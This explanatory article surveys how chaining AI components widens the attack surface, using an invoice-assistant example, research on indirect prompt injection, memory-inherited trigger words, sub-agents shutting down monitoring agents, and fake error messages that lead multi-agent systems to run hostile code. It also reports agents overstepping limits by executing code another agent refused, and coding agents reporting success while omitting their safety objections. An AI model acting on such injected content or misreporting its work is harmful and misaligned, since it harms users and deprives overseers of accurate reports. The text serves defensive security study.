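# Security risks of connected AI components: how chains widen the attack surface for manipulation

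## What are connected AI components, and what is an attack surface?

Many products that look like a single AI assistant consist of several programs that pass data to one another. A customer-service bot may combine a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with a filter for abusive messages, a searchable archive of manuals and a program that issues refunds. Each of these is a component, a part of the system that takes input and gives output. A channel is a route by which one component's output becomes another's input. Channels include messages between models, shared folders, stored memories and log files that developers later use for training.

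The AI may be only a small part of a connected system. Smith and Ingram (2025) treat it as one software component among sensors, data storage and other programs in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They also find that conventional security assessments often miss the risks specific to AI.

### The parts of an AI product

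A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. When a question comes in, software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It is attractive because an operator can change the information available to the system without retraining the model, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

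A tool is an ordinary program that a model can use, such as a web browser, a calculator or a bank's payment interface. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is a system that repeats this loop to pursue a goal.

Several models often share a larger task. One model, the orchestrator, divides the task and directs the others, called sub-agents, which each do one part and report back. NCC Group, a security consultancy, describes a tree-shaped version in which a highly trusted primary model takes the user's request, works out what it requires and delegates the work to models further down, the "leaf nodes".

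### An invoice assistant

A company might pay its suppliers using an invoice assistant made of four components. The mail reader is a language model that reads incoming e-mail and summarises anything that looks like a bill. The document store is a searchable collection of supplier documents and the mail reader's summaries. The planner, which is the orchestrator, takes the mail reader's reports, searches the store for related material, and decides what the company should pay. The payment agent is a sub-agent with the only tool that moves money.

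| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Mail reader | E-mails |
| Outsiders | Document store | Supplier documents |
| Mail reader | Planner | Reports on incoming mail |
| Mail reader | Document store | Summaries |
| Document store | Planner | Search results |
| Planner | Payment agent | Payment instructions |
| Logs of finished cases | The next mail reader | Training data |

Outsiders cannot write directly to the planner or the payment agent, but they can influence both through their e-mails, which the reader summarizes, and their documents, which the store holds.

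The training data in the last row moves more slowly than the rest. Every so often the company trains a new mail reader on the logs of finished cases, so this year's invoices affect how the assistant reads next year's mail. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a review commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists periodic retraining on updated data as a normal part of maintaining an AI system, since models degrade over time.

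### Attack surface and trust boundary

NIST's glossary entry *attack surface*, the usual reference, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, change something or extract data.

The entry applies the same wording to a single component, which matters a good deal for connected systems. Leaving aside break-ins, hostile text can enter the invoice assistant as a whole in two ways: through the mailbox and through the supplier documents. The planner's own attack surface also includes the reader's reports and the store's search results, which are inside the assistant and so don't count as entry points to the whole system. Both descriptions are correct, but someone who works only from the first will tend to regard everything inside the assistant as safe.

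An AI system's attack surface also spans its development and use. Smith and Ingram follow a system from data collection and labelling through model development to daily operation, and find that each phase exposes a further attack surface. An attacker who cannot tamper with the finished product may have been able to tamper with its training data a year earlier.

A trust boundary is a point in a system where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part. A web shop has one between its order form, where anyone can type anything, and its database, and programmers know to check what crosses it. The invoice assistant has obvious trust boundaries at the mailbox and the intake for supplier documents, and a less obvious one where the planner reads search results. Those results come from a store that mixes text written by outsiders with summaries written by the company's own software.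 If the planner treats both alike, outside text crosses the boundary unchecked. To tell them apart, the planner would need their provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what has handled it.

### Threat models and security goals

No system is secure against every attacker, so security engineers begin by writing a threat model, which states the goal, knowledge and access of the attackers they expect to face.

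Engineers traditionally sort attackers' goals by which of three properties of the system an attack would break. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain the data. An attack on it might get the invoice assistant to reveal what the company pays a competing supplier. Integrity means that data and results are complete, correct and free of tampering. A payment to a forged account number violates it. Availability means that the system works when its owners need it. An attacker could disrupt it by flooding the planner with junk until the invoices are overdue. Vassilev and colleagues keep this scheme but use the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". For systems that generate text or images, they also add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

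An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the outputs. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but defenders study them because a defence that works against them should also work against attackers who know less.

Connected systems differ most from a standalone model in the access they give attackers. In their chapter on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: control over training data, control over the model's parameters, the ability to send queries, and what they call resource control, which is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. Resource control can be easy to get, since an attacker targeting the invoice assistant needs only an e-mail account.

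A plausible threat model for the example is therefore a stranger who wants the company to pay a false account. The stranger can send e-mail and supplier documents but cannot log in, and does not know which models the company uses. This attacker can only manipulate the system, that is, steer its behaviour by controlling some of the data it takes in.

### Attacks in training and in production

In *data poisoning*, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a model learns from during training, which changes how the finished model behaves. Developers of large models collect text from all over the internet, which makes this easier. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy web domains that appear in a published list of training sources and replace their content. The term is also used more broadly to include planting documents in a store that a running system searches.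 This form of the attack happens in production and doesn't involve training.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 demonstration in which a model read traffic signs correctly until somebody put a yellow square on a stop sign, which the model then read as a speed limit sign. The attacker usually plants the behaviour during training and shows the trigger in production. Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

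An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed in small, calculated ways so that a model gets it wrong. People often cannot see the difference. The attack happens in production, on a model that nobody has tampered with. In the classic case, from 2013, a model classified a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a little noise was added.

*Prompt injection* also happens in production. It exploits the fact that a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's.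 In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads during its task, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user is often the victim. The stranger in the threat model above cannot attempt direct injection, but can attempt indirect injection by putting a sentence in an invoice.

In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object that the NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by goal and so describes identical attacks more than once, since one technique can serve several goals. They instead sort eleven attack types by technical method and place them on a diagram with a training environment and an operation environment. Sorting by method is probably more useful for someone defending the invoice assistant, because a hidden instruction in an e-mail could leak data, redirect a payment or stall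 the planner, but it enters the same way each time. The division between training and operation is less clear for this assistant, because the logs of finished cases carry production data back into training. An e-mail that arrives today could therefore also become a poisoned training example and influence a later model.

### An early argument for looking past the model

The idea that a model's security depends on its surroundings predates the current interest in agents. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), argued for it in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. "Connectionist" is an older word for neural networks and similar systems, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They observed that earlier surveys had dealt with attacks and countermeasures at the level of the AI system itself.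 They wanted an assessment of its whole supply chain, from planning and data collection through training and evaluation to operation, and of the larger IT system that contains the model.

Their recurring example is a car that recognises traffic signs. The model gets its images from sensors in the car, and its output may control the car's machinery. An attacker who tampers with the input or the output can change what the car does without altering how the model works internally. Such tampering is also harder to notice than in ordinary software, because nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network why it gave a particular answer. Other people also control much of the supply chain. Developers start from networks that someone else trained, buy or download data sets, and build on software frameworks that may contain bugs or backdoors.

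Thorough testing is unlikely to make up for this, because any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel, or 6,272 bits in total, which allows 2 to the power of 6,272 possible inputs. A good score on a test set is grounds for confidence about ordinary inputs, but it is little evidence about inputs that an attacker has searched for. Berghoff and colleagues therefore wanted evaluation repeated whenever a model goes into operation as part of a more complex IT system, and again whenever the conditions around it change. In today's terms, they did not think a component-level test, which examines one part by itself on inputs the tester chooses, could replace a system-level analysis, which examines the assembled system with its channels, its permissions and the effects of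 its actions.

They knew of no general defence that reliably withstood an attacker who understood how it worked, so they concluded that developers must combine measures at several levels. They called defences inside the model "a last line of defence", to be preceded by digital signatures on data and models along the whole supply chain, background checks on staff, people watching for odd behaviour, and perhaps several models that vote on the answer. They were cautious about voting because an adversarial example built against one model often fools another. They also reasoned that attackers will take the easiest route, which may bypass the AI altogether. Five years later, Smith and Ingram similarly reported that, for someone who already has access to the network, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical ones that fill the academic literature.

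The 2020 paper is a review with no experiments of its own, and it concentrates on integrity and computer vision. It makes a good case that a model's surroundings matter, but it does not measure how much risk each further component adds. The systems it considers mostly have one model at the centre, with conventional equipment around it. It also warns that a model that keeps learning from fresh data may give attackers a much better opportunity to poison it, and that each new version can make earlier test results obsolete. The invoice assistant's log-trained mail reader is a model of this kind.

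The BSI has since extended the approach to language models in a joint paper with ANSSI, the French national agency for the security of information systems. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) dates the paper to 12 August 2025. "Zero trust" is the principle that no part of a system should trust another merely because both are on the same network. ANSSI's summary page, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), lists recommendations that include limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. These are all properties of the assembled system that a test of the model alone would not reveal.

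In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues suggested building AI systems for safety-critical uses from small modules, because an analyst can examine a small model more easily than a large one. That is sound for each module, but the advice is incomplete for systems like the invoice assistant. Every time a designer splits one component into two, the two need a channel between them, and Berghoff and colleagues don't consider the security of that channel in their case for modules.

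## Why does connecting components give an attacker more openings?

As a system grows, the number of possible channels rises faster than the number of components. Each of n components can send data to the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) one-way channels. Four components allow 12 and eight allow 56.

Few real systems come near that maximum. The invoice assistant passes content along four of its twelve possible channels. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models agent systems as trees in which every sub-agent has exactly one parent, so eight agents have seven links, or 14 channels if each sub-agent also reports back. Shared files add channels that are easy to overlook.

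The number of channels is a poor measure of risk. A channel that carries only a date gives an attacker far fewer ways to manipulate the system than one that carries free text. Risk also depends on whether the attacker can choose any of several routes or has to get through several steps in a row.

### Routes and steps

Suppose an attacker can try five entry points, and an attack on each succeeds 5% of the time. If the result at one does not change the odds at the others, the chance that all five attacks fail is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. The attacker therefore gets in about 23% of the time, even though testing any one entry point would show a success rate of only 5%.

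When an attack requires several steps to all succeed, however, each added step lowers its chance of success. To get a false invoice paid, an attacker might have to get hostile text past a spam filter and through the mail reader's summary, manipulate the planner, keep the amount under a payment limit and avoid a clerk's notice. If each of these five steps succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵).

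A 3.1% chance of success is reassuring only if the attacker tries once. E-mails take little effort to send, and a hundred independent attempts have about a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.969^100).

If N independent attempts each succeed with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. *LaCache* (2026) applies this formula to a shared cache, a store of earlier answers that a service reuses when a new question resembles an old one. If each planted entry has a 0.42% chance of getting past the checks, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with ten entries and 19% with fifty. Simulated attacks matched the formula closely, but a match was almost guaranteed because the simulation drew each entry separately at random, as the formula assumes. The paper also notes that an attacker would need on the order of a hundred planted entries for an even chance of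 success, and ordinary monitoring is far more likely to notice a hundred entries than one.

### Where independence fails

Published prompt-injection tests can be used to check the formula against real models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for its Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using attacks collected with the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The predictions in the table apply the formula to the single-attempt rate.

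| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

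The attacker does worse than predicted in every row, most likely because the prediction relies on an average and success rates vary widely between situations. Anthropic also let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 was operating a computer. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread evenly, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the scenarios, but it did so in only one. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked there, so an attacker who happened to target that scenario would have had an even chance of succeeding within about nine tries. The 96% figure is therefore probably too high for a typical target, though too low for an unusually vulnerable one.

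In other tests, the attempts come closer to being independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reports cumulative attack success rates of 86.1% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. When the attacker only resends the same prompt, the rate after ten attempts is 93.6%.

Attackers can also benefit when a system remembers earlier attacks. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) studies systems in which a sub-agent tries to win over its supervisor. Over repeated separate runs, the success rate against Gemini-3.6-Flash rose from below 20% to around 65%. When the system kept its memory between attacks, the rate reached 100% with three attacks. Attackers also learn from attacks made on them. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies players who attack one another's defences and finds that, within a week, they reused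 10.0% of the attacks that had worked on them, compared with 0.72% of those that had failed.

Even the success rate of a single attack depends on how a model is connected. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 failed on 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical interface but on none of 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but on 3.77% of those that reached it through tools and outside content. The two sets of attacks differed, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. Still, a designer who relied on the direct-attack rate would badly underestimate the risk of connecting the model to a mailbox.

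### The confused deputy

Some openings appear only when a connection combines what two components can do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which long predates language models. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect usage statistics, the company gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

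According to Hardy, the output code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its extra permission, so this was not an ordinary bug. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which one applied to which file.

The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler refuses every file in the system directory, it also blocks people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refuses only the billing file, somebody has to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appears. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who has no capability for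 the billing records cannot pass one on. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They also worked out how it relates to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted data not influence trusted results.

The invoice assistant's planner is a deputy too. It reads text that suppliers wrote and gives orders with the company's authority. It is also easier to confuse than the compiler. The compiler's user had only one field to abuse, whereas a language model may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, NCC Group, 2024) gives the example of a model that compares financial records and can therefore read several customers' data at once. Anyone who can steer the model can get around the limits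 that apply to an individual customer. The paper recommends treating the model itself as a possible attacker and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have.

The data format a connection needs can also be an opening. In another of nccdavid's examples, a model produces comma-separated tables for a second program. An attacker who gets one extra comma into the output may be able to corrupt whatever reads it.

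### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can write, and some means of sending information out. A model that reads strangers' web pages but has no access to private data can't leak any. If it can also read private files and load a web address, a sentence on one of those pages may be enough to make it fetch a file and send it to the attacker. The data can leave inconspicuously, such as through an image that the software loads from the attacker's server or a link that the user clicks.

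The three abilities can come from three separate tools, each reasonable by itself. Willison worries particularly about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data gets out, but they cannot do that for a combination of tools that a user assembled. A single tool can also have all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Willison also relays a later case from the security firm PromptArmor, in which a poisoned web page induced Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect a user's credentials and send them out through a browser sub-agent.

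The invoice assistant has access to suppliers' confidential prices and reads email from strangers. Less obviously, it can also send information out through bank transfers, which usually include a free-text reference that the recipient can read. Willison's combination only tests for the risk of data theft, so a system that lacks part of it can still be dangerous. To get a false invoice paid, an attacker only needs the assistant to read hostile text and have a payment tool.

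Models have become harder to inject since then. Willison (2026) credits the developers' training for this, but still advises against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 0.05% of the time, but other kinds could succeed more often. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case, but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. One of his readers objected that the impossibility is unproven and that other model architectures might not have the problem.

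### What sub-agents inherit

A sub-agent needs some context from the agent that creates it, but may get far more than its task requires. Cai and colleagues studied this mainly in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, and compared it with two others, Hermes and Agent Zero. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and asked what else that would expose. They found four weaknesses and demonstrated each in OpenClaw.

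Memory was the most direct route. The researchers told the main agent to read out a file whenever a user wrote "popcorn". Then, without mentioning the file, they had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When a user wrote "popcorn" to the sub-agent, it read out the file. If every new agent gets a full copy of its parent's memory, a hostile instruction in the main agent reaches every descendant. Cai and colleagues present this full copying as the worst case. A sub-agent that starts with only a short job description will not inherit an instruction that the description leaves out.

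OpenClaw also gave sub-agents nearly all the available tools, including the command line, whatever their role. In the test, a sub-agent that did not need this access ran a program disguised as a music file and set it to start whenever the user logged in.

A copied memory also goes out of date. If the main agent finds and deletes a hostile instruction, an existing sub-agent keeps its own copy. Shared files have a similar problem. In the demonstration, the main agent checked that a file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded its approval while a sub-agent changed the contents to "COMPROMISED", and the approval remained in place.

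The fourth weakness was that one agent could control others. One sub-agent reported the bitcoin price every half-hour, and another updated it every ten seconds. When the half-hourly agent was told in plain language to stop the other one, it did so, although it had no authority over that agent. An attacker could use this weakness to switch off an agent that monitors the others.

All four attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault lies in the software around the model. Hermes and Agent Zero were less exposed, mainly because they lacked some of OpenClaw's features. The researchers showed that the attacks are possible but did not measure success rates, and they had switched on command-line access, which is not OpenClaw's default. They propose fixed permissions for each role and a shared record of revoked memories, but they base these proposals on their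 formal model and do not report testing a working version.

### Does delegation itself cause failures?

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems can fail in a way that a single model cannot. In its example, a compliance agent receives a hostile instruction from a tool and issues an approval, which the orchestrator passes on without checking. The claim is true almost by definition, since a single model has no other agents to mislead. It leaves open whether a job is riskier when several models share it than when one model does it alone.

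In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a folder of documents about fictional people, then asked coding agents questions that the genuine record answered. The forgeries contained two clues that they were fake. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a strong model that searched the folder itself accepted the forged answer once in 180 trials. When it had to delegate the search to a cheaper, weaker model, the system failed in 75 of 180. It never failed with a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, and delegation did no harm when the folder contained no forgeries. OpenAI's Codex showed the same pattern with a different forgery. It had no failures without delegation, 44 with a weaker sub-agent, and one with an equally strong sub-agent.

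The harm therefore came from having a weaker model read the evidence for the model that made the decision. The title slightly overstates the result, because the cheaper model working alone failed 136 times on the forgery that fooled the pair 75 times. Delegation also made little difference when the strong model was already easy to fool. Codex failed on another forgery 172 times alone and 180 times with help. The experimenters forced the delegation and designed the forgeries so that only a careful reader would catch them, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

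It was also hard to predict which facts the models would get wrong. Of the 136 facts that the cheaper model got wrong alone, the pair got 57 wrong, almost exactly the 56.7 expected if the two results were unrelated. One correct answer to a question is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt to manipulate the answer will fail.

### The case for splitting a system

The alternative to several connected components is often a single agent that reads the mail, searches the archive and makes the payments. Such an agent has no internal channels to attack, but it also has no internal boundaries, so an attacker who misleads it with one sentence can use all of its tools. A well-divided system has considerable advantages over this design.

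Dividing a system into components can isolate the part that reads hostile material. The invoice assistant's mail reader handles the most hostile material and has no payment tool, so an attacker who takes it over can only send the planner a misleading report. If the reader may send only a supplier number, an amount and an invoice date, the attacker can still falsify those but cannot add an instruction. Division also lets a designer limit each part's permissions. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, solves Hardy's problem by adding a component. A small launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and gives the compiler access to that file alone.

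Small parts are also easier to verify, as Berghoff and colleagues argued, and some need no model. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can ensure that the company pays only accounts on an approved list. A programmer can check that code far more thoroughly than anyone can check a language model, and no wording in an invoice will make it pay an account that isn't on the list.

Components can also check one another. Anthropic combines a filter on incoming tool results with another on outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. In a web browser test of 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without these safeguards, and none succeeded with them. The company says the two layers fail independently, but a test in which no attack succeeded cannot establish that.

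A second model is a weak check on the first if it sees only the first model's report. Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which an attacker misled one model, which then reported to another. Five models tested in the second role repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the first had been misled. When they also received the original source, none was wrong in 780 trials. In a smaller test on a real coding agent, warning the checker that the documents might be unreliable worked about as well as making it insist on a quotation.

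These divisions are a strong argument against simply counting channels, because a system with more connections can leave an attacker with fewer useful ones. Whether a given design enforces the divisions, and with what trade-offs, is a question for the discussion of defences.

### Redundancy and shared weaknesses

Redundancy means having several components do the same job so that the system still works if one fails. Suppose three models judge each invoice and the majority decides. If a hostile invoice has a 5% chance of fooling each model, and the models fail independently, the chance that it fools at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If whatever fools one model fools them all, the chance is still 5%, the same as with a single model.

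Even if only one in five of the invoices that fool the first model also fools the other two, the vote is wrong at least 1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for independent models.

Language models share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on models from several families. Participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the overlap, but real attackers can do that too. The overlap is still far from complete. The organisers published 95 attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen but failed against every closed model.

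In a simulation with 18 models, Wang and Mannby found that the models most easily misled by a forged document tended to be the least easily misled by another model's bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the forged document every time and never accepted the assertion, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted the document 8% of the time and the assertion 51% of the time. Mixing different models should therefore make a vote harder to manipulate, but it can make a chain easier to manipulate. If two such models must both approve a payment, an attacker has to find something that works on both, but if either can authorise it alone, the attacker can choose whichever trick is easier.

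### When a connection widens or narrows the attack surface

Adding a component can narrow or widen the attack surface, depending largely on whether the new route replaces an old one or is added to it. Suppose hostile e-mail reaches the planner directly and fools it 5% of the time. The company then puts a mail reader in front of the planner, so an attack through the reader has to fool both models. If it has a 10% chance of fooling each, and the two are independent, it succeeds 1% of the time. If the reader is the only way in, the risk falls from 5% to 1%. If the planner can still open the original e-mails, the attacker has both routes, and the risk rises to about 6%.

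The danger also depends on what the receiving component can do. Connecting the mailbox to a program that counts invoices adds little danger, because an attacker can at most cause a wrong count. Sending the same text to a component that can make payments, delete files, publish or create further agents lets the attacker use those powers indirectly. A connection widens the attack surface when it brings data that an outsider can influence to a component with powers the outsider lacks, or when it completes a combination such as Willison's.

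Even a well-placed connection reduces an attacker's openings only if something at the boundary limits what can cross it. That limit might be a fixed format with no room for instructions, a permission that the sender's text cannot expand, or a check against evidence the attacker doesn't control. For example, the planner could compare the account number on an invoice with one the company confirmed by telephone. The mail reader's report that the invoice is genuine would not be an adequate check, because that claim may have come from the invoice itself.

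## How does false or hostile input gain trust as components pass it on?

Suppose a stranger posing as a supplier e-mails the invoice assistant a new bank account. The mail reader shortens the message to one line saying that the supplier has changed its account, and sends that line to the planner. The line comes from a component that the company built and has the same form as every other report from the mail reader. It doesn't show that the only evidence for the change is an e-mail from an unknown address.

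*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this missing information *provenance loss*. It calls the result *safety attribute laundering*, in which the altered text appears to have more authority than its origin warrants. Even if the claim itself comes through intact, the planner can no longer determine, even by inspecting the wording, whether it is an outsider's assertion, the mail reader's own inference, or company policy.

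*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) defines this more formally. A claim's warrant is the observations behind it and the valid inferences that connect them to the claim. A boundary, such as a tool or a model, launders a claim if the claim enters with weak warrant and leaves with strong warrant without any new observation or valid inference. Comparing the new account with one that the supplier confirmed by telephone would add an observation. Summarising the e-mail adds neither an observation nor an inference, even if three more models summarise the summary.

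Where a model finds a text affects how the model treats it, even before another component has handled the text. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same hostile instructions in different places and counted only the runs in which the agent had read them. An agent using GPT-5.4 obeyed 2.6 times as often when the instruction was in a project's documentation files as when it was in code or data files. Two of the seven kinds of attack account for nearly all of that difference, and several of the others failed almost everywhere. The most vulnerable places also varied between models.

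When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the hostile instruction without comment. In one set of tests, GPT-4o explicitly rejected the instruction in only 0.7% of failed attacks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33.2%. Ignoring the instruction protects the model that reads it, but this is less useful in a chain because the next component gets no warning about the document.

### Instructions and evidence

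The stranger's e-mail could contain an instruction, such as an order to pay a certain account at once, or false evidence, such as a forged letter about a change of bank. Instructions to the software are out of place in an invoice, and developers train models to ignore them. But a forged letter looks like the documents the assistant is meant to process, and the assistant would be right to act on a genuine one.

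Wang and Mannby's experiments with forged records showed how much harm delegating to a weaker model can do. They also tried an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers, but every system they tried it on resisted, and the forgeries that worked contained no instructions.

An instruction may still get through if it looks like part of the system's normal operation. Besides results, agents exchange status reports, such as a notice that a file is missing or a page would not load, and the orchestrator uses these reports to decide which agent to call next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks made through these reports.

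In the simplest version, a user asks for the contents of a file, and the orchestrator sends the request to an agent that reads files. The attacker has put a fake error message in the file, claiming that the file can only be viewed by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error. The orchestrator tries to work around it, as it would with a real error, by asking another agent to run the file. The attacker's code then runs on the user's computer.

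Each agent did roughly what its designers wanted. The file reader reported what it found, the orchestrator looked for another way to finish the task, and the last agent ran a program at the orchestrator's request. Triedman and colleagues treat this as a case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the sub-agents turn the attacker's request into output that is trusted because it comes from a trusted agent. The request only has to get through once, unlike an instruction that copies itself from agent to agent.

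### How often the hijacking worked

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with two models from OpenAI and two from Google. They tried three of AutoGen's several ways of coordinating agents. The table covers an attack that starts on a web page and leads the system to download and run a hostile file. The researchers combined two wordings of the user's request with three fake error messages and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs for each pairing of model and orchestrator. The last two columns show how often the systems ran hostile code after an ordinary prompt injection and after a direct request from the user.

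| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

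The paper's headline range of 45% to 64% covers its averages for the five orchestrators. Plain averages of the model figures in the table are mostly higher, from 48.5% to 76.5%.

Systems using GPT-4o never ran the hostile code when the user directly asked them to, and they explicitly refused 72% of the time. After the hijacking, they ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts. A developer who tested GPT-4o only with direct requests would have considered it safe.

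Other attack routes worked less reliably. When a single web page contained both the fake error and the code, average success rates against AutoGen fell to between 19% and 22%. A page that showed the text only as a screenshot succeeded 27% to 36% of the time. Attacks through a local file almost never worked against MetaGPT (3%), although the web attack succeeded 45% of the time on average.

The comparison with ordinary injection is less clear-cut than it looks from the numbers. The researchers took three injection templates from earlier work but wrote the fake errors specifically for this attack. They also didn't test the same fake error on a single agent that could both read files and run code. The results are good evidence that resistance to known injections doesn't carry over to the whole system, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from having several agents and how much from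 better wording. Trail of Bits, a security company that reproduced the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit, describes it as a variant of prompt injection in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*.

### Warnings that go no further

Some systems ran the code even after one of their agents had objected. In an AutoGen run, the agent responsible for writing code refused to produce the hostile program. The file-reading agent then wrote the program itself, adding a comment that it was dangerous and nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

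Triedman and colleagues don't give a rate for such cases, but the cases show why an agent's refusal may not stop the system. The orchestrator received a report that the task had succeeded, but the report omitted the agent's objection, the only part that mattered for safety, so the orchestrator couldn't react to it.

A check on one channel can also fail because hostile input arrives through another. Trail of Bits built a demonstration in which a model screened web content for hostile instructions. The attack bypassed the screening because the instruction was in the web address the user had pasted in, which the designers of such a system might reasonably have treated as the user's own words.

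### Requests from another agent

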